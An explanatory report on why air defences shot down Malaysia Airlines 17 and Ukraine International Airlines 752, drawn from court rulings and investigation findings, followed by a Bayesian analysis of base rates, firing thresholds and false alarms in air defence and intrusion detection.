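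A crew that knew the airspace was closed to airliners below 32,000 feet (about 9,750 metres) would have had a good reason to hesitate, because this target was flying above that limit. Military aircraft were also allowed to fly that high, but the two that Ukraine had lost earlier that week were much lower. Ukraine put the An-26 lost on 14 July at 6,200 to 6,500 metres and the Su-25 attack jet lost on 16 July at 6,250 metres, while the airliner was at about 10,100 metres.

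The JIT found that Ukraine's air force began to fly higher after separatists shot down a large transport aircraft, and that this was why the separatists wanted longer-range missiles. A crew that had come to shoot down high-flying military aircraft could easily have taken a high-flying radar echo for one of them. It is unknown whether anyone had told the crew about the airspace closure or the airliners flying above it.

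The closure was meant to let Ukrainian military aircraft fly higher, out of reach of fire from the ground, not to protect airliners from a weapon like Buk. Ukraine had said that a more powerful weapon than those used earlier had brought down the An-26 and the Su-25, and the types it suspected could also reach airliners at cruising height. The Safety Board concluded that Ukraine had enough reason to close the airspace completely. It added that countries at war hardly ever do so, and that no other state or airline had recognised the danger in time. According to the BBC's *MH17 report*, about 16 military aircraft, including helicopters, were lost over the region in the weeks before the shootdown.

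### Where the launcher came from

When the trial of four separatist commanders ended on 17 November 2022, the judges found that a Buk TELAR had crossed from Russia the night before the shootdown and fired from a farm field near Pervomaiskyi (District Court of The Hague, *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing*, 2022). After the launch, the separatists hurried it back across the border.

The evidence for this came from many places:

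- photographs of the smoke trail, taken from two towns, whose lines of sight cross just west of Pervomaiskyi;
- satellite images in which part of the field looks burned after 17 July and does not on 16 July;
- intercepted calls about the launcher's journey, which match the positions of the callers' phones;
- fragments of a Buk missile embedded in the cockpit;
- a separatist fighter, known as M58, who saw the missile go up and then saw the launcher with one missile missing.

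The JIT traced the launcher to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade in Kursk. It found that 15 distinctive features of the launcher in Ukraine matched those of one filmed in a Russian military convoy in late June.

The JIT also looked into who had agreed to supply it. In June, Girkin, the separatists' defence minister and a Russian citizen, had asked for "decent anti-aircraft systems with trained personnel". In the second half of that month, a meeting at the Russian president's executive office decided to submit a request for heavier air defences to the defence minister and President Putin, and the request was granted. The Public Prosecution Service's *JIT MH17* (2023) reports strong indications that Putin made the decision, but not complete and conclusive proof. It is not known whether the request mentioned a Buk.

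### Who gave the order?

The Hague court could not determine who gave the order to fire, or why, but it did determine who had deployed the launcher. Dubinskiy, a senior separatist commander, had arranged for it and ordered its transport. Kharchenko, his subordinate, escorted and guarded it. Girkin had the authority to stop its use, although the court found no proof that he knew this launcher was there before it fired. The court sentenced all three to life in prison in their absence.

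The judges acquitted the fourth man, Pulatov. He knew about the launcher, and he and someone using a number that probably belonged to its crew had tried to call each other, but none of the calls connected. Prosecutors had presented him as the link between the separatists' aircraft spotters and the launcher, and a spotter's report is one obvious way a wrong identification could have reached the crew. The judges thought the prosecutors' account of his role was speculative at best.

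The JIT's search higher up the chain of command was also inconclusive. On the day of the shootdown, the separatists' prime minister, Borodai, spoke by telephone more than twenty times with a general in the FSB, the Russian security service. The calls were encrypted, and investigators do not know what was said.

### Did the crew think it was a military aircraft?

The judges in The Hague held that the crew fired deliberately, because launching a Buk takes trained people and a fixed series of steps. They also held that the crew believed the aircraft was military.

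The most direct support comes from the witness M58. He said that the fighters near the launch site were happy at first because everyone, including the commanders, was saying that a military transport had been hit. Some drove to the wreck and came back about an hour later looking sombre, and one told him that there were children's toys lying around. The judges found inconsistencies in M58's account of times and distances, but thought he was unlikely to be wrong about such a change of mood.

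M58's testimony is good evidence that nobody around the launcher expected an airliner, but weaker evidence about the crew. He was at a checkpoint, and he was repeating what other people told him after the missile had hit. His testimony does not show whether the crew had checked the aircraft's height, heard over the radio that a transport was coming, or simply assumed that any aircraft in that direction was Ukrainian.

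The JIT tried to answer this question by finding the crew. From 193 names in a Russian deployment to the border, it picked out 35 officers who could have operated a TELAR. A witness who had heard about the crew from someone in the Russian army gave two names, and a third officer came up in chat messages. The JIT could not confirm any of this. The telephone attributed to a crew member was active in Ukraine only on 17 July, and no one had tapped it. In 2023 the JIT suspended its work, saying that it could not establish why the crew had fired, what their assignment had been or what information they had.

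The crew's mistake made little difference to the guilt of the three convicted men. They did not belong to any state's armed forces, so the court held that they had no right to shoot at any aircraft, including military ones. The judges accepted that intending to hit a military aircraft made the men less culpable, but still imposed life sentences because the consequences were so grave. Regular Russian soldiers might be immune from prosecution for ordinary acts of war, so a case against them would depend on whether the launch was a war crime. The Joint Investigation Team said it could not determine that without knowing how the decision to fire was made.

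### Russia's denial

Russia denies that any Russian Buk was in eastern Ukraine and has refused for that reason to answer questions about a crew. Almaz-Antey, the state-owned company that makes the Buk, placed the launch near the village of Zaroshchenske instead. Pulatov's lawyers used the company's work and an American agency's reports to suggest that a Ukrainian launcher near the village had fired at an Air India flight coming from the east and hit the Malaysian flight by mistake.

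The judges rejected this partly because of how the missile finds its target. The Air India aircraft was out of range at the time. A launcher aiming at it would have pointed its beam east, so an aircraft coming from the north-west would have returned no reflection for the missile to follow. The missile would also have had to make something like a U-turn.

The judges gave no weight to Almaz-Antey's calculation of the launch site because independent Dutch and Belgian experts could not follow how the company had reached it. They also rejected a defence argument about a bow-tie-shaped piece of steel from a crew member's body. Only one type of Buk warhead contains pieces of that shape, and each weighs 8.1 grams. The defence, citing Almaz-Antey, said the piece from the body was too light at 5.7 grams, but some of the warhead's pieces had broken down to 2.5 grams in a test explosion.

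In response to the claim that the recordings and images were fake, the judges said they could not imagine anyone producing so many kinds of evidence so quickly without leaving a trace. They added that material from the Russian authorities had repeatedly proved to be forged or altered.

Russia has a better point about the open airspace. According to Sputnik (2022), a Russian state news outlet, the foreign ministry complained after the verdict that the court had not properly examined why Kyiv had left the sky open over a war zone. The Safety Board had made much the same criticism of Ukraine seven years earlier. A full closure would have kept the airliner away, but Ukraine's failure to order one has no bearing on who fired.

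### The rulings since 2025

The Hague verdicts are final because nobody appealed. The later cases concern Russia as a state, which can be responsible even if no court identifies the launcher's crew.

In May 2025 the ICAO Council upheld a complaint by Australia and the Netherlands. It found that Russia had broken the main treaty on civil aviation, the Chicago Convention, which bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

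In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible, in a case brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands. Like the judges in The Hague, it thought that the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. It did not need to decide who had fired, because it held Russia responsible for both its own soldiers and the separatists. It faulted Russia for failing to make sure that the target was military. On that reasoning, a state cannot defend itself by arguing that its crew did not know the aircraft was civilian, because it had a duty to find out.

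Russia took the ICAO decision to the International Court of Justice. In June, RuNews24.ru's *Россия дала бой Совету ИКАО* (2026) quoted the foreign ministry's position that the decision was politically motivated and legally unfounded and should be annulled in full. By November Russia's aim had widened, and ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026) reported that it intended to use the case to expose bias among the investigators and the courts that blamed Russia.

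## Why did Iranian air defence fire on Ukraine International Airlines 752?

Iran has admitted that its forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines 752, so there is an account from the side that fired, something the investigators of Malaysia Airlines 17 never got. The flight, a Boeing 737-800 bound for Kyiv, took off from Imam Khomeini airport outside Tehran at 06:12 local time on 8 January 2020. Less than three minutes later, the operator of a Tor launcher fired a missile at it.

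Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board published its final report in March 2021 and blamed a run of errors by that operator. Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, had a team of civil servants check this account against public evidence and classified intelligence. In the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), the team agreed with Iran about much of what the operator did but disagreed about how he came to be in a position to do it.

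### High alert, open airport

On 3 January an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, a senior Iranian general. At about 02:00 on 8 January Iran replied by firing about 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American and allied troops. Iran expected the United States to strike back, so it put its air defences on their highest alert and moved mobile launchers to temporary positions around Tehran, some of them under the airport's flight path.

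The launchers belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a force separate from Iran's regular military. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded its aerospace branch, later said that "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire". He also said the air defence network had detected incoming cruise missiles several times that night and had told every unit to watch for them. No American missiles came. An operator who heard those warnings was already expecting a cruise missile when he thought he saw one.

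According to the final report, Iran's military had rated the risk of misidentifying an airliner as "very high" for flights crossing the border with Iraq, "high" on four parallel north–south airways in the west of the country, and "low" for departures from Imam Khomeini airport. The military therefore banned flights between Iranian and Iraqi airspace, cleared the four airways of traffic and kept the airport open, on condition that it approved each departure.

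The rating for the western airways was based on the argument that controllers would have too little time to redirect aircraft if the Americans struck. Canada's forensic team replied that they would also have too little time to redirect an aircraft climbing out of Tehran. Controllers did not stop using the four airways until about 05:15, three hours after Iran's own strike, and Iran did not publish a notice to pilots about it until 10:23, after Flight 752 had crashed. It published no warning for the Tehran area. Iran had also planned to stop departures "in the event of a conflict", so it is hard to reconcile the continued departures with Hajizadeh's repeated warnings of incoming missiles.

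Flight 752 went through the one safeguard that applied to it. Its pilots asked to start their engines at 05:51, the request reached a joint civil and military coordination centre at 05:54, and the pilots received clearance a minute later. The military therefore had the flight's details about 20 minutes before the air defence operator noticed the aircraft.

### The sequence in Iran's final report

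The Tor-M1 is a tracked vehicle that carries its own search radar, tracking radar and missiles, with a crew of three or four. Its range of only 12 to 16 kilometres makes it a point-defence weapon. But it can engage more kinds of target than a ship's gun like Phalanx. The defence publisher Janes describes it as able to intercept aircraft as well as cruise missiles and other guided weapons, so filtering targets by speed and height does not exclude airliners.

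The times below come from Iran's investigators, except for the first, which comes from Hajizadeh. The Canadian team found no reason to doubt the times from take-off onwards, but it doubted Iran's claims about the launcher between 04:54 and 06:07.

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 00:00 | The launcher arrives at Bidkaneh, west of Tehran |
| 04:54 | It moves 100 metres, and its direction system is left 105° out |
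| 06:07 | The crew switches it from standby to operation |
| 06:12 | Flight 752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects the airliner and classes it as a threat |
| 06:14:19 | He tries to report it to his coordination centre, and the message does not get through |
| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | The missile explodes near the airliner |
| 06:15:09 | He fires the second missile |
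| 06:18:23 | The airliner hits the ground |

### How a compass error moves an aircraft

A Tor's radar measures the direction of a target relative to the vehicle. To place the target on a map, the system needs the vehicle's own heading, and an error in that heading carries over to every target on the screen.

Compass directions run clockwise, with north at 0°, east at 90°, south at 180° and west at 270°. Suppose an airliner is 20 kilometres from the launcher on a bearing of 145°, roughly south-east, and is flying on a heading of 307°, roughly north-west. These numbers are illustrative, but the directions match those of the real flight. If the launcher's north is wrong by 105°, the display adds 105° to both figures. The bearing becomes 250° and the heading becomes 412°, which is the same as 52°.

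| | Real aircraft | Aircraft on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from launcher | 20 km | 20 km |
| Bearing from launcher | 145° (south-east) | 250° (south-west) |
| Position | 11 km east, 16 km south | 19 km west, 7 km south |
| Heading | 307° (north-west) | 52° (north-east) |
| Speed, height and rate of climb | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The error rotated everything on the screen around the launcher's position. Flight 752 was climbing away from the airport, but it appeared to be coming from the direction of Iraq and flying towards Tehran.

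Iran's earlier figures roughly agree with this. Binnie (2020), covering an initial Iranian report for Janes that July, noted that it put the error at 107° and gave the airliner's false bearing as 52° in the text and 56° on the map. This bearing only makes sense as a heading, because something arriving from Iraq could not first appear to the north-east. Subtracting 107° from 52° gives a true heading of 305°, close to the airliner's north-westerly course.

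The aircraft is approaching the launcher in both columns, because the rotation leaves its heading 18° away from a straight line to the launcher. A crew with an aligned display would also have seen something flying towards them, since the launcher was near the departure route, but they would have seen it come from the airport.

The rotation also did not change the aircraft's apparent climb. An airliner two minutes after take-off climbs steadily, while a cruise missile normally flies low and level, so the operator may have had the same clue on his screen that the crew of Vincennes misreported in 1988. The Canadian team did not know how precisely this model of Tor displayed height, and Iran has not said whether the operator checked the aircraft's height.

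The Tor operator may have been watching the wrong part of the sky. Operators can be assigned a sector to watch. If his was meant to face Iraq, the misalignment had turned it towards traffic departing Tehran, and the experts the team consulted thought he could have become fixated on whatever entered it.

The team was less sure how the alignment error arose. A launcher that travels on a trailer is normally switched off and can lose its alignment, so the crew has to realign it on arrival. A launcher moving 100 metres would probably drive itself and would not normally need realigning. The error therefore seems more likely to have happened at the midnight arrival, although the team could not confirm this.

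### Why this flight?

Before Flight 752 took off that morning, nine airliners had left Imam Khomeini and 21 had landed. Eight of the nine left after Iran's strike on the bases. Four left after the launcher's reported move at 04:54, the last of them a Qatar Airways flight at 05:39. They flew much the same route as Flight 752.

Flight 752 did nothing unusual. It kept to its approved course at a normal speed and height, and its transponder answered civil radar until the first missile exploded. It had left late because the airline had to unload some baggage to get the aircraft under its weight limit, a common reason for delay.

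On Iran's account, the state of the launcher set Flight 752 apart from earlier departures. If the crew kept the launcher on standby from its move until 06:07, Flight 752 was the first airliner to depart while the launcher was misaligned and its radar was on, so nobody had an earlier chance to notice the mistake.

The forensic team doubted that a crew told to expect an American attack at any moment would have left its radar off for more than an hour. It thought the launcher had probably been operating throughout, and concluded from its information, some of it classified, that Iran had tracked several targets and could not tell airliners from threats. If the launcher was operating, earlier departures should also have appeared to the operator to be arriving from Iraq. He should have reported them, and his commanders, who were supposed to know which flights were leaving, should have noticed that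 his bearings were wrong.

But if the operator had already reported several such contacts and heard that they were airliners, he would have had good reason to expect another one. Iran's version therefore better explains why he fired on this flight and not on the Qatar Airways one, while Canada's is a more believable account of a launcher on high alert. It is also possible that the radar was on and the operator reported nothing until Flight 752. The launcher's recorders might settle the matter, but Iran has not let outsiders examine them.

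The team's view of the commanders also relied on how armed forces usually operate these weapons, as part of a battery with a command post. Iran may not have done so, as Janes reported that satellite imagery showed another Iranian Tor operating alone in October 2019. But Iran's own rules required the operator to check targets with a coordination centre, so someone was meant to be able to correct him.

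### The call that did not get through

Iranian procedure required the operator to contact the coordination centre, have the target identified and wait for an order before firing. Iran's investigators wrote that he sent the target's details at 06:14:19, but that the message never arrived and does not appear in the centre's recordings. Twenty seconds later he fired without an order. Hajizadeh said that the operator had ten seconds to choose and "made the wrong decision".

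Hajizadeh suggested that the communications network was either overloaded or jammed. Tehran's military prosecutor found no solid evidence of jamming or a cyberattack, and neither did the Canadian forensic team, which thought overload more likely. Overload could mean that the link could not carry the traffic the alert produced, or that staff at the other end could not keep up with it. But overload should have cut off other launchers too, and Iran has not reported that it did. The forensic team also could not confirm that the operator had tried to call.

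Even if the operator did call, he had no permission to fire without a reply. The safeguard failed because the vehicle could fire without the order and the operator, believing that a cruise missile was coming, had a strong reason not to wait. The Tor, which NATO calls the SA-15, is among the first things an attacker tries to destroy.

Iran's military already had information that could have prevented the shootdown. Its coordination centre for civil and military traffic had the flight plan and, according to Iran, live civil radar data. Iran has not disclosed whether any of this reached the launcher's crew or their immediate commanders.

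The launcher might have had other ways to identify the aircraft. Some Tors carry friend-or-foe equipment, but Russian sets are known to send their queries in a different frequency band from the one airliner transponders use, so a working transponder may not have replied. The Tor can also carry a television camera, which might have picked up the airliner's flashing lights in the dark. Some armies with older systems mark the civil air lanes on their radar screens by hand. Nobody outside Iran knows which of these the crew had or tried.

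### Thirty seconds between missiles

The operator fired the second missile 30 seconds after the first, and 13 seconds after the first had exploded. Security cameras recorded both launches. Many air defence crews fire two missiles in quick succession and then check the result, but this operator seems to have fired one, seen that the target was still flying, and fired another.

That gave him more time to reconsider than the ten seconds Hajizadeh cited. The Tor steers its missile by radio from the ground, and missile experts told the Canadian team that the operator could probably have stopped either missile from hitting by breaking off its guidance. The first missile was in the air for 17 seconds. Iran reported that the launcher registered the second as a failed strike, but it appears to explode on video. The damage it did, if any, is unknown. The pilots had survived the first explosion and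 started to deal with the emergency, and the aircraft seems to have been turning back towards the airport before it crashed.

### One operator's error, or many people's?

For three days Iranian officials denied that a missile was involved and blamed an engine fire or a technical fault. An armed forces spokesman called the reports of a missile "psychological warfare". Yet the pilot of an Iranian airliner coming in to land had told the control tower he had seen missiles in the air, and Hajizadeh later admitted that he had known a target had been hit but "had no permission to say anything". Iran admitted shooting down the aircraft after Canada and others presented their evidence.

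By then bulldozers had cleared much of the crash site. The association of victims' families (PS752 Justice, 2023) criticises Iran for failing to secure the site, for the delay in analysing the flight recorders and for breaches of international rules by its accident investigators. These complaints affect how far anyone can trust Iran's final report, because there is little evidence to test it against.

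The report's scope is also a problem, because Iran's investigators treated the military's conduct, apart from the operator's own errors, as outside their remit. They did not examine his training, what the rest of the crew were doing, or why his commanders missed the misalignment. Canada's Transportation Safety Board, which had observer-like expert status in the inquiry, objected. The forensic team had information it could not confirm that the operator may have been a trainer on the Tor, which would make lack of skill a poor explanation.

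The investigators suggested that the airline should have followed events on social media and restricted its own flights, though they acknowledged that no other airline leaving that day had done so. American regulators had barred their own carriers from Tehran's airspace at 03:40, citing the "potential for miscalculation or misidentification". But Ukraine was not on the distribution list for the notice, and the airline replied that it could not have been in the pilots' briefing.

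The Canadian team concluded that senior Iranian officials shared the blame because they had expected a counterattack, put launchers beside a working airport and warned no one. It found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown. The tower controllers were clearly surprised by what the incoming pilot told them. There had been rumours about two passengers who missed the flight, but they had missed it for unrelated reasons. Iran rejected the Canadian report, according to Rudaw's *Canada says Iran reckless in downing Ukrainian flight*.

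The Canadian team's case against the senior officials is stronger than its case against the operator's immediate commanders. The alert, the position of the launchers, the fact that the airport was open and the lack of a warning are all on record, whatever the operator's screen showed. What his commanders could have noticed depends on whether his radar was on, which is still disputed. The team also had no access to the site, the witnesses or the launcher, as it acknowledged.

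### The court cases

No international court has yet ruled on whether Iran broke the law. Two cases are under way, but in 2026 the parties are still arguing over whether either can go ahead.

In July 2023 Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom sued Iran at the International Court of Justice under the 1971 Montreal Convention, which obliges states to prevent and punish attacks on civil aviation. According to the Government of Canada's *Application under the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (2023), the convention covers the "unlawful and intentional" destruction of an aircraft in service, so Iran's claim of error could matter a great deal. The operator meant to destroy his target, but if he took it for a cruise missile, it is less clear that he intended to destroy an aircraft in service. Iran has raised preliminary objections, which the four states answered in May 2025.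 In January 2026 they were still waiting for the court to set a hearing date, according to Particle.news' *Canada Marks Six Years Since PS752 With Renewed Push for Accountability*.

The four states also complained to the ICAO Council in January 2024 under the Chicago Convention, the treaty under which the Council later ruled against Russia over Malaysia Airlines 17. In March 2025 the Council decided that it could hear the complaint. Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice a month later, and its application again described the aircraft as "shot down in error" during a heightened alert (Iran, 2025). The four states filed their written reply on 27 March 2026 (Interfax-Ukraine, *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial against Iran*, 2026).

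Iran has brought its own case against Canada for allowing people to sue Iran for damages in Canadian courts. In 2022, an Ontario court awarded C$107 million, plus interest, to the families of six of the dead, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ICJ Asked to Open Case Against Iran over Downing of Flight*. By mid-2021, an Iranian military prosecutor had announced that ten people had been indicted, without naming them or giving the evidence against them.

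The forensic team thought that staff at Ukraine International Airlines very likely knew little about the danger. But Ontario's highest court has upheld a ruling that the airline must pay the families full compensation, Particle.news reports.

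## How does harmless traffic change the odds that an alarm is right?

The same alarm from the same equipment can be nearly always right in one place and nearly always wrong in another, because the places differ in their base rate, the share of observed objects that are threats. The base rate is low for a crew watching a busy civil airway and high for a crew under missile attack on an empty sea. Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, gives the size of this effect.

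### Bayes' rule in odds

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds that an object is a threat are the probability that it is a threat divided by the probability that it is harmless, so if one contact in ten is a threat, the odds are 1 to 9. A crew has prior odds before it looks at a new piece of evidence and posterior odds afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

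An alarm's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the alarm is if the object is a threat than if it is harmless. It equals the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes’ Theorem*, 2003). If a detector raises an alarm for 99% of threats and 1% of harmless objects, its alarms have a likelihood ratio of 99.

Evidence that is equally likely from a threat and from harmless traffic has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that an alarm is right, however threatening it seems. For example, a missing Mode IV reply doesn't help a crew tell an enemy bomber from an airliner, because neither can send that encrypted military reply.

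### When should a crew fire?

A probability is not yet a decision. The crew also has to weigh the two errors it could make. Let Cw be the cost of a wrongful engagement, Cm the cost of a miss, and p the probability that the object is a threat. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Cw, since the crew is wrong whenever the object is harmless. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × Cm. Firing is the cheaper choice, or at least no worse, when

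p ≥ Cw / (Cw + Cm)

If shooting down a harmless aircraft is as bad as missing a threat, the threshold for firing is a 50% chance that the aircraft is hostile. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives a more general rule that also counts the costs of correct decisions, such as the price of the missile. He notes that it can be rational to act against the more probable explanation, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

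The 1987 attack on USS Stark killed 37 people, and Iran Air 655 had 290 on board when it was shot down in 1988. These figures give rough estimates of the deaths from failing to stop an attacker and from shooting down an airliner. A captain who considered only lives, and counted them equally, would fire if the probability of a real threat was above 290 / (290 + 37), or about 89%. The formula does not determine how he should weight those lives, but if he gave his own sailors ten times the weight of strangers, the threshold would fall to about 44%. It would be lower still if he feared losing the whole ship.

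The firing rule and Bayes' rule combine into one condition: fire when the prior odds times the likelihood ratio is at least Cw / Cm. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) note that base rates and the severity of each kind of error affect the best decision only through a single combined ratio. A crew that considers a miss twice as bad will therefore fire on the same evidence as a crew that thinks the odds of an attack are twice as high. An investigator who knows only that a crew fired cannot tell whether it overestimated the danger or was willing to risk shooting down a harmless aircraft.

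### One detector in three settings

Suppose the detector with the likelihood ratio of 99 examines 10 million objects in each of three places.

| Share of objects that are threats | Threats that raise an alarm | Harmless objects that raise an alarm | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 990,000 | 90,000 | About 92% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 990 | 99,990 | About 1% |
| 1 in a million | About 10 | About 100,000 | About 0.01% |

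Working in odds gives the same answers. In the first of the three places, the odds of a threat are 1 to 9 before the alarm and 99 to 9, or 11 to 1, after it. In the second, they are 1 to 9,999 before the alarm and 99 to 9,999, or about 1 to 101, after it. The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row because nearly everything is harmless in all three places, while the number of real alarms falls from almost a million to ten.

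For half the alarms to be right, the posterior odds must be 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio must equal the number of harmless objects per threat. If the detector catches a share d of threats and the base rate is b, the false-alarm rate it needs is

d × b / (1 − b)

Suppose a detector catches 99% of threats and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless objects. For its alarms to be right at least half the time, its false-alarm rate can be no higher than about 11% if 1 object in 10 is a threat, 1 in 10,100 if 1 in 10,000 is, and 1 in 1,010,000 if 1 in a million is. The detector meets only the first of these limits. When threats are rare, the limit roughly equals the proportion of objects that are threats. Catching more threats hardly helps, since going from 99% to 100% raises the likelihood ratio (the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate) only from 99 to 100, while cutting false alarms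 from 1% to 0.1% raises it to 990.

Suppose a crew believes that half of all contacts are hostile. Its prior odds are 1 to 1, so an alarm raises them to 99 to 1, and the crew treats the alarm as 99% certain. If only one contact in 10,000 is really hostile, the alarm is still 99% likely to be false. The crew's mistake is in its prior odds, not in its understanding of the detector. Experience can easily produce such a mistake, as on Vincennes, where the crew had heard about far more challenges to Iranian military aircraft than to airliners.

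Elkan proves that such an error can be corrected without repeating the test. The correction expresses the crew's answer as odds, multiplies it by the true prior odds and divides by the assumed ones. Here the 99% becomes odds of 99 to 1, and 99 × 1/9,999 brings it back down to about 1%. The correction works only if nothing but the base rate differs. If the harmless traffic in the new place also looks more like an attack, the likelihood ratio has changed too.

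An unidentified aircraft leaving a military airfield during a battle is more likely to be hostile than an average aircraft, so a crew should start from a higher base rate than the share of threats among all aircraft in the sky. But if the crew has already raised the base rate because of the battle, it should not count the battle again as evidence against that particular aircraft.

### What does a crowd change?

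More harmless traffic lowers the base rate of threats, gives a crew more chances to make a mistake, and makes it easier to confuse one object with another.

A low base rate of attackers makes each alarm less believable, even where traffic is light. A remote radar post that saw one airliner a day and one attacker in 30 years would have a base rate of about 1 in 11,000. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it would have only about four false alarms a year, but nearly all its alarms would be false.

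More traffic means more wrongful engagements in total, even if each alarm is just as likely to be right. If a battery tracks ten times as many airliners and ten times as many attackers, the base rate of attackers stays the same, but the battery fires on ten times as many airliners.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed how the Patriot missile system performed in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Over 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which the Board summarised as a friendly-to-enemy ratio of 4,000 to 1. If each of the 60 deployed Patriot units had seen every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million sightings of friendly aircraft, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three mistaken engagements. Patriots did fire on coalition aircraft in two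 incidents, killing three aircrew.

The Board also found that Mode IV, the encrypted friend-or-foe system, had worked very poorly. If it failed for one friendly aircraft in ten, a missing reply would be ten times as likely from an enemy as from a friend. But with odds of 4,000 to 1 against an object being an enemy, there would still be only about one chance in 400 that an object that did not reply was an enemy.

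Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, when many of the objects on the screen really are missiles. Its operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software, which makes sense in such an attack.

Confusing one object with another is a different problem, because it makes the evidence itself less reliable. Suppose an airliner is flying near a military aircraft that any sensor would class as hostile, and one in 20 readings attributed to the airliner comes from the military aircraft. The chance of a false alarm about the airliner is then 95% of 1% plus 5% of 99%, or about 5.9%. The likelihood ratio falls from 99 to about 17, although nothing is wrong with the sensor. The crew of the Vincennes probably made this kind of mistake when it attributed a reply from an aircraft on the ground to the airliner.

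Sharing data between units should help, but only if they can agree on which track is which. The Defense Science Board found that American systems, including Patriot and Aegis, could not reliably do this, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

### Reports that agree

A second report can make a doubtful alarm much more credible if it is independent of the first. Likelihood ratios of independent evidence multiply, so two such alarms from detectors like the one above have a combined ratio of 99 × 99, or 9,801. With one threat per 10,000 objects, the second alarm raises the probability of a threat from 1% to almost 50%.

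People in one control room, listening to the same circuit, seldom judge independently. Suppose the second operator has heard the first one's call, and agrees with it 99% of the time when it is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. His agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1, so the probability that the alarm is right stays at about 1%, even though two people are now sure of it.

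Repeated readings may add no evidence if they share a source of error. If an aircraft has no radio for a frequency, seven unanswered calls on that frequency are no better evidence of a threat than one. Two units' alarms also don't count separately if both come from one faulty transponder.

Elkan explains that naive Bayesian classifiers, which treat every clue as independent, tend to produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1. They usually still rank cases in the right order, so a crew can use their output to decide which contact to examine first. But a crew that used those probabilities in the firing rule would shoot too readily.

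### Waiting for more evidence

The statistician Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) gives the classic rule for how long a crew should go on collecting evidence. The tester chooses acceptable error rates, then multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the observations as they arrive. He declares a threat when the product reaches an upper limit, declares the object harmless when it reaches a lower one, and otherwise takes another observation. To catch 99% of threats with 1% false alarms, the limits are about 99 and 1/99.

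*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) applied the method to computers that probe a network for weak machines. A scanner does not know which addresses are in use, so most of its connection attempts fail. Jung and colleagues assumed that 80% of a harmless visitor's attempts succeed, compared with 20% of a scanner's. Each failure therefore multiplies the ratio by 4, and each success divides it by 4. Three straight failures bring the ratio to 64, which is too low to classify the visitor as a scanner, but a fourth brings it to 256, which is high enough.

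On average, the test needs 5.4 attempts to catch such a scanner. If scanners succeeded 40% of the time, it would need 11.8, because they would behave more like harmless visitors. Stricter limits on false alarms also increase the number of attempts needed.

Four failures are not enough when scanners are rare, though. If one visitor in 10,000 is a scanner, a visitor must fail seven times in a row before it is more likely than not to be a scanner. If one in a million is, it takes ten failures. A hundredfold increase in harmless traffic per scanner therefore requires only three more observations. With enough time and independent observations, a defender can identify scanners even on a very crowded network.

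Neither condition is easy to meet. Radar readings taken a second apart give almost the same information about an aircraft's intentions, so a crew may have hundreds of readings but only a few independent observations. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their formula fails when observations depend on each other. A network scanner that alternated exactly between working and dead addresses would never trigger a decision, because every step up in the score would be followed by a step down.

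An air defence crew also has a limited time to decide, whereas Wald's test keeps the average wait short but has no deadline. *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016) works out the best policy for an experiment with time limits, which is to demand a constant amount of evidence for most of the available time and then quickly lower the requirement. The requirement drops because waiting is valuable only while there is time to learn something. Cw / (Cw + Cm) is therefore a rule for the last moment. A crew that passes the threshold earlier should often hold its fire, since another look may clear the aircraft.

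The case for waiting is even stronger if an answer at the deadline is worth as much as an early one. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) shows that, for measurements with bell-curve noise, the best test then never declares a detection before the deadline.

When a crew has very little time to decide, what it expects beforehand may matter more than anything its sensors can add. *Hitting probabilities for fast stochastic search* (2024) analyses a mathematical model of someone who gathers evidence and must decide quickly. As the deadline gets tighter, the chance that the decision matches the person's initial bias approaches certainty, even if the evidence favours the other answer. The Tor operator near Tehran fired 43 seconds after he detected Flight 752, on a night when his commanders had repeatedly warned of cruise missiles.

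### Axelsson's argument about computer networks

The same arithmetic applies to intrusion detection software, which searches records of network activity for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Only 20 of the million daily records would then relate to an intrusion.

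At that base rate, even software that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would be right. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the site would get about 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of its alarms would be right.

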